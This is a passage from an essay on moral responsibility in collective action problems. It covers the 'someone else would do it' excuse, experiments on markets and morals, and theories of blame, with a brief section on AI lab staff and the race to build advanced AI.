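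In his replies, Yarkoni accepts that cutting a corner may sometimes be a researcher's best option. He asks only that people take some of the responsibility, as we expect of a driver who gets a speeding ticket. Other commenters objected that bad incentives work by favouring people who are already willing to compromise, and that appeals to conscience will never change enough scientists to matter. They may well be right, which is a reason not to rely on blame, but the researchers could still deserve some.

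### "If I don't, someone else will"

In 2016 the British foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, faced a motion in Parliament to stop selling arms to Saudi Arabia. He answered that other Western countries with fewer scruples would quickly supply the weapons instead. Andrew Fastow, who as finance chief of the energy company Enron helped to hide its losses, later said that the company would have replaced him if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the plea to excusing a murder because someone else would have committed it. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, quote both men as examples of the replacement excuse. The argument runs like this:

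1. If I refuse, someone else will do the same thing.
2. The victims will then be no better off than if I had done it.
3. Refusing would cost me something.
4. Refusing would therefore hurt me and help nobody, so nobody can reasonably demand it.

Johnson's version goes further, since he claimed that the replacement would be worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a case like that in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, hates chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he turns it down, a keener man will take it and push the work along faster. Judged by results alone, George should take the job. Williams doubted that this was right, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we do that we don't have for what we fail to stop others doing. The people whom the keener man's weapons would kill might think that George had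 put keeping his hands clean above their lives, but even they could hardly say that he was to blame for weapons he had refused to work on.

The first step of the argument is often only roughly true. Suppose a factory poisons 40 people a year for as long as it has an engineer to run it, and the engineer resigns. The owners have a 90 per cent chance of replacing her after three months and a 10 per cent chance of never replacing her. Her resignation spares ten people during the three months and, on average, three more in the rest of the year. After that it spares an average of four a year. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an online essay about AI firms, adds that a successor will probably be less skilled, or the company would have hired him first. A less skilled engineer might poison fewer people by running the factory more slowly, or he might poison more.

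A person who uses this excuse may also help make it truer, by making others more likely to act the same way. Holzmann (2026), in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, reports a survey experiment, run with Alexander Danzer, in which people chose between money for themselves and lower carbon emissions. When participants could tell themselves that somebody else would consume whatever they gave up, they made more selfish choices and came to think such choices were more common and more acceptable.

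### Mice, markets and donations

Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran the best-known experiment on markets and morals in 2013. Some participants chose between 10 euros and the life of a mouse. Others bargained in a market where a buyer and a seller could split 20 euros, and a mouse died if they agreed on a price. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) reports that 45.9 per cent of those who decided alone were willing to kill a mouse for 10 euros, compared with 75.9 per cent in the market.

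The market may not have caused the difference. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir got the same main result but pointed to a flaw in the comparison, which was that the traders had made their choice repeatedly while the people deciding alone had made theirs once. When both groups repeated the choice, the difference disappeared. In a separate experiment, Ziegler and colleagues also had both groups repeat the choice, but still found that markets made people somewhat more selfish. In either case, Falk and Szech's market was a poor test of the "someone else would do it" excuse, because each person could trade only once and a trader who refused could often prevent a death.

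Falk, Neuber and Szech tested the excuse more directly. In their experiment, 124 people each decided alone whether to take 10 euros and have one mouse killed. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing the others' choices. Anyone who chose to kill got 10 euros, and if even one person did, eight mice died. The mice were healthy but of no use for research, and the laboratory would normally have gassed them, so the experiment saved some. Participants learned this only afterwards.

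The researchers then ran the same test with a choice between keeping 10 euros and giving 15 to a charity for children with cancer. In a group, one selfish choice cancelled the whole donation of 120 euros.

| Selfish choice | Share deciding alone | Share in groups of eight | Result in the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill for 10 euros | 46.0% | 58.6% | All the mice died |
| Keep 10 euros, not give 15 | 39.7% | 58.3% | No group gave anything |

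A simple calculation shows why a group can do so badly. Let *p* be the chance that the other seven all refuse to kill, and *c* the value in euros that a participant puts on the lives of eight mice. The mice die anyway if anyone else kills, so the expected harm of her taking the money is *p* × *c*. If she looks only at results, she will take the 10 euros whenever *p* × *c* is below 10. If each of the others refuses 54 per cent of the time, as people did when alone, the chance that all seven refuse is about 1.3 per cent. A participant who looks only at results would then take the money even if she valued the mice at 700 euros.

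Participants did seem to reason like this, because those who thought they were less likely to make a difference killed mice more often. In the charity experiment, people greatly overestimated the chance that their choice would matter, as did outside observers whom the researchers paid for accurate guesses. The excuse was therefore, if anything, more accurate than the people using it believed. Still, 17.9 per cent of those who were certain that they could not save the mice refused the money.

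From participants' choices and beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9 per cent would kill *eight* mice for 10 euros if the decision were theirs alone. On that estimate, most of the 58.6 per cent who killed in groups would have refused if they had thought it would save the mice. The table gives a higher figure, 46 per cent, for people deciding alone, but they had only one mouse to kill. If that figure applied to the groups, nearly four-fifths of those who killed would have done so anyway, and for them the excuse would be a pretext. On the lower estimate, most took part in something they would not have done by themselves, which makes them less callous than they look but does not settle whether they had an excuse. All eight members of a group could truthfully say that the mice would have died anyway, yet the mice would have lived if all eight had refused.

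In another version of the charity experiment, the eight people in each group chose one after another, knowing what had happened so far. Of those who went first, 43.3 per cent took the money, about the same share as among people who decided alone. Once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95 per cent of those who came later took the money too, and only two of the 30 groups gave anything. The researchers suggest that some first movers hoped to set an example, or did not want to be seen as the one who destroyed the donation. In a surprise second round, 76.7 per cent of first movers took the money, after most had seen their example fail in the first round.

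### Does a social norm defeat the excuse?

The excuse that someone else would do it may have little force where everyone agrees that an act is wrong. Most people, for example, would not steal an unlocked bicycle merely because someone else is sure to take it before morning. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested this by comparing situations in which another participant could take a selfish action if the first declined with situations in which nobody else could. In their 2017 working paper, they reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm classed the action as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could step in. Bartling had described the same pattern in an earlier talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (2015), in which he said that people behaved as if they cared only about their own conduct when a norm was clear,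 but looked to the outcome when it was not. Bartling and Özdemir are more guarded in the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), saying only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

A market experiment by Ziegler and colleagues suggests one reason for caution. Five buyers and five sellers traded an imaginary good, and every sale cancelled a donation of about 1.50 euros to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Each person could trade one unit in one version and three in another, larger market. In a further version, anyone could supply or buy everything on offer, so nobody could stop a sale by refusing. In that version, 83 per cent of participants tried to make trades that earned them next to nothing, compared with 16 per cent in the single-unit market and 32 per cent in the three-unit one. The same thing happened in groups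 made up of people with close to average concern for the donations, so a few ruthless traders were not responsible for the result.

These participants had a norm against what they were doing. In the published version of the study, *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), 841 of 1,022 people rated it as inappropriate to take 1 euro for oneself instead of giving 1.50 to UNICEF. Participants from all three kinds of market disapproved of trading about equally, but where others could replace them, they traded anyway. The researchers also gave some traders information from earlier sessions that led them to expect others to trade more, and these people traded more themselves.

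The two sets of results may be compatible if a norm has to be very clear or very strong to restrain people. It is easier to disapprove of something on a questionnaire than to lose a sale to a rival. Either way, someone who calls a trade inappropriate and then makes it can't claim she saw nothing wrong with it.

### A duty to agree, not to abstain

The philosopher Baylor Johnson argued in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003) that nobody using an unregulated commons has a duty to cut her own use to a sustainable level, because she has no reasonable expectation that this will save the resource. If one herder holds back, for example, another herder's cow may just eat the grass she leaves. Johnson thought her duty is to work for a collective agreement that changes everybody's incentives, such as a quota or a law, and to keep to it once it exists. In his view, people who demand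 restraint before there is an agreement are mistakenly applying the obligations we would have under one.

The herder's case combines parts of the three pleas. She has no assurance that others will hold back, she would lose something by holding back herself, and other people's cows may replace hers. But Johnson does not excuse her. Like Hobbes, he leaves her with a duty to help make cooperation safe.

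In Hardin's pasture, an extra cow earns its owner 100 francs and costs each of the 100 herders 2. The argument that someone else would do it is strong if a neighbour adds a cow whenever a herder leaves hers at home, since she ends up 100 francs worse off than if she had added her own and the pasture is in the same state. But if nobody takes up the grass, the argument is weak, because she gives up 98 francs and spares the other herders 198. This does them some good even though it doesn't save the pasture. Johnson's test, whether restraint can be expected to avert the tragedy, does not count this good. That omission matters more for climate change, which can be more or less severe, than for a lake whose fish either survive or die.

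Marion Hourdequin replied to Johnson in 2010 that a person of integrity tries to make her private conduct fit her political commitments. Someone who campaigns for limits on flying and flies every weekend seems inconsistent. Hourdequin also argued that Johnson treats people as too isolated, when they notice and respond to what others do. Johnson's view can accommodate much of this second point, because a herder who sets an example that makes an agreement more likely is working for that agreement. Hypocrisy is harder to accommodate, because a campaigner who flies constantly may be doing all that Johnson asks of her, but she will find it difficult to persuade anyone that she means it.

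Like Sinnott-Armstrong, Johnson has to explain why one citizen's letter or vote makes more difference than one cow. He could answer that laws and quotas have sometimes saved a commons, whereas uncoordinated restraint rarely has. A more practical worry is that people can easily pretend to fulfil a duty to support an agreement by saying they would welcome a law and then carrying on as before.

The replacement excuse may also make people less willing to support such a law. In another of Holzmann's experiments, some participants shared a market with a second consumer who could buy what they left. They were five percentage points less likely than others to vote for a carbon price if the money went into the general state budget, though not if it went to other uses. How someone behaves when an agreement is on offer is a better sign of sincerity than a declaration of support. Someone who votes against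 the agreement, or pays others to defeat it, fails in the one duty that Johnson says she still has.

### The people who build advanced AI

The leading AI companies are racing to build systems that some of their own staff consider extremely dangerous, and critics disagree about whether to stigmatise the people who build them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, but said the company was trying its best.

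Supporters of stigma can argue that people who believe this can't claim ignorance, and that few of them would face ruin if they left. Opponents reply that decent people can work for a reckless company, some of them to make it safer, and that calling them evil rules out persuading them.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued on behalf of the whole country that "We can't pause" because China won't. A model described by UChicago Harris (2026) partly supports him, since firms in it may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. But in the same model, when a firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too.

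An OpenAI employee, commenting on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, wrote that colleagues do say someone else would do their work if they didn't. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, asks anyone who races because a rival would be worse to check that the rival is really close, try alternatives and decide in advance when to stop (*Principles for the AGI Race*, 2024).

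OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called racing at all costs "absurd". New York legislator Alex Bores accuses the company of working to weaken or defeat mandatory audits. OpenAI says it is developing safeguards that governments do not yet require. If Bores is right, executives who publicly ask for rules while paying lobbyists to block them have a much weaker excuse than a junior engineer who would welcome the rules.

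## Is blame justified by desert or by its effects?

Suppose a skipper overfishes without a good excuse. His neighbours agree that he acted wrongly, but they disagree about why they should blame him. Some say he deserves it. Others think blame is justified only if it leads him, or somebody who hears about it, to fish less. Both sides will usually blame the same people. They disagree when blame would be deserved but useless, as with a player who keeps her tokens in the last round and goes home, or useful but undeserved, as with a player misled by the instructions.

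### The desert view

According to the desert view, we should blame a person only for what she did, and only because it merits blame. McGeer (2014) adds in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* that, on this view, she would merit the blame whether or not it improved her later conduct.

The desert view fits how people usually think when they blame. A player who resents another for keeping her tokens in round three is thinking about that choice, not about how to influence the next round. The view also rules out blaming the innocent, and it makes sense of blaming people nobody can influence any more, such as a skipper who emptied a fishery and died rich.

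It is hard to explain why a past wrong should make it right to cause somebody pain now. A defender of desert may answer that condemning wrongdoing is good in itself. In the draft paper *Working out how blame works*, Jefferson (2026) observes that people commonly give up on desert at this point. Some doubt that we have the free will it requires, and others think that harming a person can be right only as a means to something better.

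The worry about free will comes from a demanding idea of desert, on which a person deserves blame only if she is the ultimate source of what she does. That seems impossible if determinism is true, that is, if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. But a defender of desert can use a weaker condition. Brink and Nelkin, for instance, ask whether the wrongdoer had a fair opportunity to avoid the wrong, and we seem able to judge that without knowing whether determinism is true.

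### Strawson on resentment

The philosopher P. F. Strawson tried to get past this dispute in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. He divided most philosophers into "pessimists", who think determinism would leave blame unjustified, and "optimists", who think it would not. The optimists he had in mind defended blame as a way of regulating behaviour. He thought both sides had neglected what it is like to blame someone.

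People care a lot about whether others regard them with good will, indifference or contempt, and they demand a reasonable degree of good will from each other. Strawson thought that we feel resentment when someone fails to show us this good will, indignation when someone fails to show it to others, and guilt when we fail to show it ourselves. He called these feelings, along with gratitude, forgiveness and others, reactive attitudes. They depend more on the attitude behind an act than on the harm it does. A stranger who steps on a man's hand by accident may hurt him as much as one who does it out of contempt, but only the second gives him reason to feel resentment.

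An excuse removes the grounds for resentment by showing that the person meant no ill. Strawson also described exemptions, which apply to people who cannot understand or meet the demand for good will, such as small children and people with severe delusions. We may have to restrain or treat such people, and Strawson called the detached view we then take of them the objective attitude. When we resent someone, we therefore regard her as a responsible person who could have done better. Strawson thought we can tell responsible people from exempt ones well enough without settling whether determinism is true.

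If blame responds to attitudes, a person can merit it without doing measurable harm. A visitor who drops her wrapper in a clean park because she thinks only other people need to be tidy shows contempt for them, even if one wrapper makes no measurable difference to the park. But a skipper who would gladly have fished less if he had trusted the others to do the same shows no contempt for anyone. On Strawson's account, the skipper's neighbours have little reason to resent him, even though he did far more harm than the visitor.

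### Smart's schoolboys

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had defended a version of the optimists' view a year earlier. His 1961 paper compares two boys who neglect their schoolwork. Tommy is so stupid that neither threats nor promises make him less likely to do it again. The other boy is lazy, and threats can get him to work. Smart thought we are justified in holding only the lazy boy responsible, because only he responds to threats. Determinism is no obstacle, since a threat works by helping to cause what the boy does next.

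Instrumentalism about blame is the view that blame is justified by its effects on how people behave. Its simplest form does not require anger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart treated blame as a kind of grading, which a person can do without feeling anything.

Smart's account gives odd results if we apply it one case at a time. It would not justify blaming a player who defects in the last round and then leaves, unless someone else might learn from the blame. It also makes holding a person responsible look much like training a dog, since dogs respond to rewards and punishments too.

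### Building better moral agents

Manuel Vargas's *Building Better Beings* (2013) and Jefferson's *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (2019) keep Smart's idea that influence justifies blame, but they hold that blame should make people more sensitive to moral reasons, so that they understand why an act was wrong as well as stopping it. They also apply the justification to the general practice of blame, which is justified if it makes people morally better over time than the alternatives would. A particular act of blame can belong to a justified practice even if it influences no one, so the other players may be indignant at the last-round defector even if she never hears of it.

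McGeer describes how resentment could have this effect. By expressing it, the critic shows the wrongdoer that he thinks she can do better. She may apologise, explain herself or get angry in return, and even an angry reply can show that she knows others are holding her to a standard. Suppose a skipper tells his neighbour that he is furious about how much the neighbour caught last week. The neighbour snaps that everybody took as much. Then he looks at the figures, finds that they did not, and offers to stay ashore for a few days. The first skipper forgives him, and both now have a clearer idea of what they owe each other. A fine might have cut the catch just as much without this exchange or the understanding it produced.

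The philosopher Miranda Fricker has a similar view. In *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), she treats telling a wrongdoer that you blame them as the basic form of blame, and argues that its purpose is to bring the two people's moral understanding closer together.

But the shared understanding may be a bad one. Jefferson imagines Miss Watson in *Huckleberry Finn* blaming Huck for helping her slave Jim to escape. Her blame might be effective in reinforcing her community's norms, but those norms are not worth reinforcing. Similarly, skippers who have agreed to hide their catches may blame the one who talks to the inspector. Those who think blame is justified by desert face a similar problem, since Miss Watson would say that Huck deserved her blame.

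Instrumentalists disagree about who counts as responsible. Vargas gives a separate account of the abilities a responsible person needs. Jefferson makes responsibility depend on whether being held responsible can develop or sustain someone's moral sense. On this view, children are partly responsible, which is why a parent who tells off a child for kicking another explains more and punishes less than she would with an adult. A psychopath who could not learn to respond to moral reasons would not be responsible, though others might still have to restrain him.

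Jefferson also accepts that, strictly speaking, the dead are not blameworthy. On this view, the rich skipper who emptied the fishery was blameworthy while he lived but no longer deserves blame, though condemning him now may restrain living skippers who care how people will remember them. This is hard to believe, because his neighbours' complaint is about what he did to the fishery, and his death has not changed that.

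### Could it justify blaming the innocent?

Instrumentalists justify blame by its effects. Critics say they assign people undeserved blame, confuse being responsible with being held responsible, and offer the wrong kind of reason for blame. Klampfer replies to these objections in *Consequentializing Moral Responsibility*, but claims only to have made instrumentalism a serious rival to the desert view.

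The most worrying charge is that instrumentalism could justify undeserved blame. Suppose a harbour master tries to frighten his skippers into fishing less by publicly and falsely accusing one of them of exceeding his quota. An instrumentalist can reply that making false accusations is a bad practice, because people have less reason to cooperate if they risk blame either way. But a single false accusation that nobody discovers might not have this effect.

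Jefferson discusses the closely related problem of blaming someone who did the act but is not a responsible agent. An instrumentalist could accept such blame when it benefits enough other people, or could stop counting benefits to others. Jefferson rejects both options and gives two replies. The first is that nobody learns much from blaming people who are not responsible. If a severely autistic teenager who cannot speak attacks his family under stress, someone who treats him as fully blameworthy has misunderstood both him and morality. The second is that people have a right not to be blamed when they are not blameworthy, and benefits to others cannot outweigh that right.

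The first reply does not help the skipper who kept to his quota, because onlookers who believe the harbour master may draw the right lesson about overfishing from a false example. Only the right not to be blamed protects him. Jefferson argues that an instrumentalist can consistently accept such a right, because instrumentalism about blame is a theory of how to respond to wrongdoing, not of all morality. That seems correct, but accepting the right reintroduces something very like desert. Blame would then be justified only if its target is blameworthy and the practice of blaming has good effects. This view is more plausible than either Smart's or one on which effects never matter.

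### The wrong kind of reason

Critics say that the good effects of blame might make us want to blame the skipper, but do not show that he is blameworthy. Similarly, if someone offers a geographer 1,000 francs to believe that the earth is flat, the money gives her a reason to want the belief but is no evidence that it is true. Strawson's pessimist complains that usefulness is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as we understand it.

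Jefferson replies that we look back to decide whether someone acted badly, and look forward only to decide how to respond. A neighbour who believes that the skipper did wrong can still choose whether to shout at him, talk to him quietly or let it go, and can sensibly consider what each would achieve. This reply works well for blame that people express, but less well for private resentment, which nobody chooses in the same way.

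McGeer defends a more indirect approach by comparing blame with friendship. Friendships make the world better, but a man who helps his friends only after working out the general good is not much of a friend. Someone who wants the good that friendship brings should therefore think like a friend most of the time and reconsider when she notices a warning sign, which Philip Pettit calls a "red light". For example, she should help a friend move to a new apartment without deliberating, but think again if he asks for help moving a body. Likewise, people should blame wrongdoers in the ordinary way until something, such as a sign that the wrongdoer is delusional, prompts them to step back.

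McGeer thinks this was Strawson's own position, but admits that few other scholars agree. Strawson's last page gives some support for her reading, since he writes there that we may have good reason to drop or change such practices if they turn out not to work as we believed. He objected to treating them *only* as tools: "Our practices do not merely exploit our natures, they express them."

### Treating people as things to manage

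A critic might accept all this and still think it disrespectful to blame people in order to improve them, as if they were dogs being trained. Jefferson replies that a dog's owner only wants the dog to stop, whereas someone who blames a person wants that person to understand why she should stop. This aim rules out methods such as a device that gives skippers a mild shock whenever they exceed their quota, which might save the fish but would teach the skippers nothing about what they owe each other.

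Even so, an adult who tries to improve a colleague's moral understanding can be insufferable. McGeer's description of blame as an exchange partly addresses this problem, because the person blamed can answer back. If the skipper's neighbour had produced figures showing that he took no more than anyone else, the skipper should have apologised to him. A critic who says she is offering moral education is managing the other person if nothing he says could change her mind.

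### Praise and blame where one person makes no difference

These instrumentalists mostly assume that the person they blame has done wrong. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, often cannot assume this in large collective action problems, because an act that changes nothing does not seem wrong. Many of them, like Kagan, have tried to show that one person's act might make a difference.

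Schmidt (2025), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Blame*, suggests that they have concentrated too much on whether the act is right or wrong, and should also ask when to praise or blame the person. Even if one person's veganism does not change the overall outcome, consequentialists might still recommend praising her for it. Schmidt calls this the Reactive Attitude Approach and bases it on recent instrumentalist theories of blame. With the help of those theories, one can make the case for it in five steps:

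1. Praising and blaming are themselves things people do, so a consequentialist should judge them by their own results, separately from the results of the act they are about.
2. If enough people cooperate, everyone is better off.
3. Where people praise cooperators and blame defectors, more people cooperate and more people care about cooperating.
4. These benefits are greater than the pain and bad feeling that the blame causes.
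5. There is therefore good reason to have a practice of praising cooperators and blaming defectors, even if no single act of cooperation changes the outcome.

A consequentialist who separates acts from blame in this way has a precedent in Derek Parfit's idea of "blameless wrongdoing". In his example, a mother gives her own child a small benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. She acts wrongly by consequentialist standards, but we should not blame her, because she acts out of a love that it would be bad for her to lose. The Sunday driver's case is the reverse, since there may be reason to blame her even though her drive did no harm.

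Schmidt argues that the approach captures important intuitions. It can explain why people admire the vegan and think less of the driver without finding a hidden effect of either person's choice. It also avoids the dispute between Kagan and Budolfson about buffers and thresholds in the chicken trade. The third and fourth steps depend on evidence about how people react to praise and blame.

Justifying blame by its effects is weakest on fairness. If the driver did nothing wrong, blaming her to influence others looks much like the harbour master's false accusation, and the right that protects his victim should protect her too. To answer this, a consequentialist needs to find some fault in the driver, even if the drive itself was not wrong. Perhaps she did not care whether it did harm, and people with that attitude do a lot of damage elsewhere. Praise is less of a problem, since hardly anyone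 has a right not to be praised.

### Does one act of blame make a difference?

Suppose a friend criticises the Sunday driver and she gives up her drives. If the drives made no difference to the climate, giving them up makes none either, so the criticism hasn't helped the climate. Someone who excuses the driver because one drive changes nothing therefore seems bound to excuse a friend who keeps quiet for the same reason.

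The difficulty remains even though the practice as a whole is valuable, because the practice would survive without any particular rebuke or compliment. Criticising people is also unpleasant and can end friendships, so people are tempted to leave it to others, which economists call second-order free riding. Other people could blame the friend for her silence, but each of them could then ask what difference their own criticism makes.

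The difficulty is slightly less severe for blame than for driving, because some critics reach many people. Suppose a better outcome requires another 10,000 people to cooperate. The driver's friend can persuade one of them, but a television presenter with two million viewers who persuades one in a hundred gains 20,000, enough to secure the outcome on her own. Each person persuaded may also persuade others. A driver who stays at home may set an example too, so this last advantage is one of degree.

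A rebuke can also do good apart from any effect on the collective outcome. A student whose friend tells him off for littering in a huge park may become more considerate in the kitchen he shares with three other people, where his choices matter to all of them. Jefferson and Vargas hope for this kind of benefit, and a single conversation can contribute to it. But any harm is just as immediate. If the friend is sure to hurt him and unlikely to change him, the effects of speaking give her little reason to do it.

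An instrumentalist can use the usefulness of blame to justify either individual acts of blame or the practice as a whole. Queloz (2020), in *The self-effacing functionality of blame*, attributes the first view to McGeer and the second to Vargas. The two views differ on a rebuke that achieves nothing. Vargas can defend it as part of a useful practice. On McGeer's view, it may have been wrong, although the person who made it had the right habits. Either way, the case for the practice supports being disposed to praise cooperators and criticise defectors, but does not require everyone to speak up every time.

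### Can blame work if people think it is only useful?

Queloz thinks instrumentalists have correctly explained why blame exists but misunderstood what justifies it. He imagines a society with "bare blame", in which people blame each other only because it is useful. A hypocrite in this society might not care about a moral reason himself but still blame others for ignoring it, because life goes better if they take it seriously.

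Queloz argues that bare blame would fail because of how it looks to the person on the receiving end:

1. Blame normally makes someone more responsive to moral reasons only if she thinks it is justified. Otherwise it may frighten her or make her resentful, but it will not make her sorry.
2. She cannot think it justified while remaining indifferent to the reason she ignored, because the blame succeeds only if she comes to care about that reason.
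3. Once she does care about it, she sees the blame as justified by what she did. Its usefulness is no longer what justifies it in her eyes.

Since people who blame others are sometimes blamed themselves, Queloz concludes that blame works only in a community where people understand it, at least some of the time, as a response to moral reasons and not as a tool. He calls blame "self-effacing" because its usefulness depends on people blaming for reasons other than its usefulness. He thinks those other reasons justify blame, while its usefulness explains why people have the practice and should feel comfortable with it.

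Queloz also doubts McGeer's suggestion that someone can stably hold both views at once. If I believe that my resentment is really justified by its good effects, the moral reasons I give for it start to look like a useful pretence. Queloz calls this the alienation effect. Bernard Williams had similarly complained that such a theory best suits a society in which the people who know the real justification are not the people whose behaviour they are changing. Dale Miller replies that resentment is too resilient for an occasional calculation to spoil it. Queloz answers that if reflection has so little effect on resentment, it cannot improve our habits of blame either.

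Jefferson finds the case against instrumentalism unconvincing. No consequentialist about blame thinks the wrongness of the act is irrelevant, since blame is by definition a reaction to wrongdoing. It is also unclear why anyone should object to being blamed by someone who wants her to behave better. This answer is good but incomplete. A skipper can believe both that he did wrong and that his neighbour is shouting at him in the hope that he won't do it again, and he may think better of the neighbour for it. Queloz's three steps count heavily against the hypocrite, who cares *only* about the effect, and much less against a sincere critic who has also thought about the effect.

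Jefferson and Queloz still disagree about what would follow if angry blame turned out to do more harm than good. Jefferson thinks it would then be unjustified and that we should give it up as far as we can. Queloz thinks that blame can be pointless, or not our best option, without being unjustified. Both would probably advise the skipper's neighbour to try something else, but only Jefferson would tell him that his anger was no longer justified.

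### Blaming strategically

Campaigners often consider the likely results when choosing whom to blame and when. On Brink and Nelkin's account, blame rests on a belief that the person is blameworthy, so a campaigner who does not believe her target did anything wrong is only pretending to blame him. The pretence works only as long as he does not notice it. If he does, he has good reason to dismiss her, and he may be slower to believe sincere critics afterwards.

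She is in a better position if she thinks that a thousand people did wrong and names one of them because he is famous. She can tell him truthfully what he did, so Queloz's argument does not count against her. He can still ask why she singled him out, and she ought to be willing to say the same about the others. It is easier to defend keeping quiet about someone who deserves blame because speaking would only make him more stubborn. That requires no pretence, and Queloz allows that deserved blame is not always the best response.

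If bad publicity frightens a factory's managers into filtering their waste, the river gets cleaner whether or not they are sorry. But people who act out of fear have no reason to behave well when nobody is looking. In Queloz's example, a person notices that Tom dislikes seeing him torture kittens, so he decides to do it when Tom is away. Blame that merely frightens people is therefore a poor way to protect fish far out at sea, where nobody can see what a skipper catches.

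Blaming the Sunday driver is harder to justify. If she asks what she did wrong, a campaigner who thinks the drive was harmless can only reply that blaming drivers reduces traffic, which does not answer her question. The campaigner needs a complaint that is true of this driver, such as that she acted unfairly or with indifference. If no such complaint is true, it would be more honest, and perhaps more effective, to praise the neighbour who cycles and ask the driver to vote for the fuel tax.

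## When does the prospect of blame change what a person does?

A player who expects to be blamed for keeping her tokens may contribute them instead. Whether she does depends on how much she minds being blamed, and on how much more likely she is to be blamed if she keeps the tokens than if she contributes them.

### The deterrence condition

In the four-person token game, a player who keeps her 20 tokens ends up 12 tokens better off than if she had contributed them, whatever the others do. Let *B* be the number of tokens she would give up to avoid being blamed. Let *p* be the chance that the others blame her if she keeps her tokens, and *q* the chance that they blame her if she contributes them, perhaps because they misread the results.

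1. If she defects, she gains 12 tokens and expects blame to cost her *p* × *B*.
2. If she cooperates, she forgoes the 12 tokens and still expects blame to cost her *q* × *B*.
3. Defecting therefore adds (*p* − *q*) × *B* to the blame she expects.
4. She does better by cooperating only if (*p* − *q*) × *B* is more than 12.

Suppose *B* is 30, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1. Defecting then adds 0.5 × 30 = 15 to the blame she expects, so she cooperates. If *q* rises to 0.3, defecting adds only 0.3 × 30 = 9, so she defects, even though the others blame defectors as often and as harshly as before.

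Harsher blame can make up for blame that often falls on the wrong people, but the harshness needed rises quickly as accuracy falls. If *p* − *q* is 0.3, *B* has to be above 40, and if *p* − *q* is 0.1, *B* has to be above 120. If the others blame cooperators as often as defectors, no amount of harshness will deter anyone from defecting.

The figure of 12 applies to a player who cares only about her tokens and about being blamed. If defecting would also make her feel guilt as bad as losing 5 tokens, the prospect of blame only has to be as bad as losing 7. Mild disapproval may therefore be enough to make people cooperate if they were already close to doing so.

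### What the person has to know and care about

The chances *p* and *q* are the player's estimates before she chooses. If nobody has told her that the others think keeping tokens is wrong, she expects no blame for it, and their anger afterwards comes too late to affect that choice.

The others must also be able to see what happened and who did it. If they see only the size of the pot, they know that somebody kept tokens but not who. They may then blame nobody or guess who it was, and the more they guess, the closer *p* and *q* get.

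Blame can't influence someone who has no alternative, such as a player whose contribution a software fault keeps deleting. A skipper who will lose his boat unless he overfishes has a choice, but his neighbours' disapproval is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of keeping the boat.

Finally, *B* depends on who does the blaming. A skipper may care a great deal what his crew think of him and not at all what journalists in the capital think. If he enjoys annoying his critics, *B* is negative, and their blame gives him another reason to overfish.

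In an assurance game, it takes less blame to change a player's choice. Suppose the pot pays out only if all four players contribute everything. Without blame, a player needs to be at least 62.5 per cent sure that the other three will contribute. If defecting adds 15 to the blame she expects, she needs to be only about 16 per cent sure, since 0.16 × 32 + 15 is just over 20. If she is the only one who fears blame, she will usually lose her tokens for nothing. If all four fear it, each also has better reason to expect that the others will contribute. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* distinguishes these two effects. The prospect of punishment can discipline people who would otherwise give too little, and it can assure willing people that the group will reach its target.

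### When critics make mistakes

*Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017) describes an experiment that shows how mistakes affect the condition. Each of six players either kept 20 points or put them all into a pot that returned 0.4 points per point to everyone, so defecting again gained a player 12 points. Players could then pay 2 points to take 6 from anyone they chose. In some sessions, each player had a 20 per cent chance of seeing any given cooperator as a defector, or any given defector as a cooperator.

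The researchers also tried rules under which a player was punished only if at least two, or at least three, others chose to punish that player. The table shows how many more points a defector could expect to lose than a cooperator, depending on how many of the other five players were willing to punish apparent defectors.

| Willing punishers | No mistakes, each acts alone | Mistakes, each acts alone | Mistakes, two must agree | Mistakes, three must agree |
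|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Three | 18 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 9.1 |
| Four | 24 | 14.4 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Five | 30 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 22.3 |

If players make no mistakes, three willing punishers are enough to make defecting a bad choice. If players can make mistakes, it takes four punishers when each acts alone, but only three when two must agree to punish, because two people seldom make the same mistake about the same cooperator. The researchers therefore expected the two-person rule to work best when players could make mistakes.

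In the sessions where players could make mistakes, cooperation rose by about 30 percentage points when each player punished alone, but hardly at all under either rule requiring agreement. The calculation had taken the number of willing punishers as given, but under those two rules players were far less willing to punish apparent defectors than in sessions without mistakes. Players who could make mistakes also earned less under every punishment rule than they had without punishment. *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2022) reports another experiment, in which people contributed less and punished more as punishment became more random, and their gains fell by 45 per cent.

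### A tipping point

So far *B* has been fixed, but people may mind blame less when many others also defect. Suppose *B* is 40 times the share of people who cooperate, and *p* − *q* is 0.5. Defecting then adds 20 times that share to the blame a person expects.

| Share who cooperate | Cost of blame (*B*) | Extra blame expected from defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
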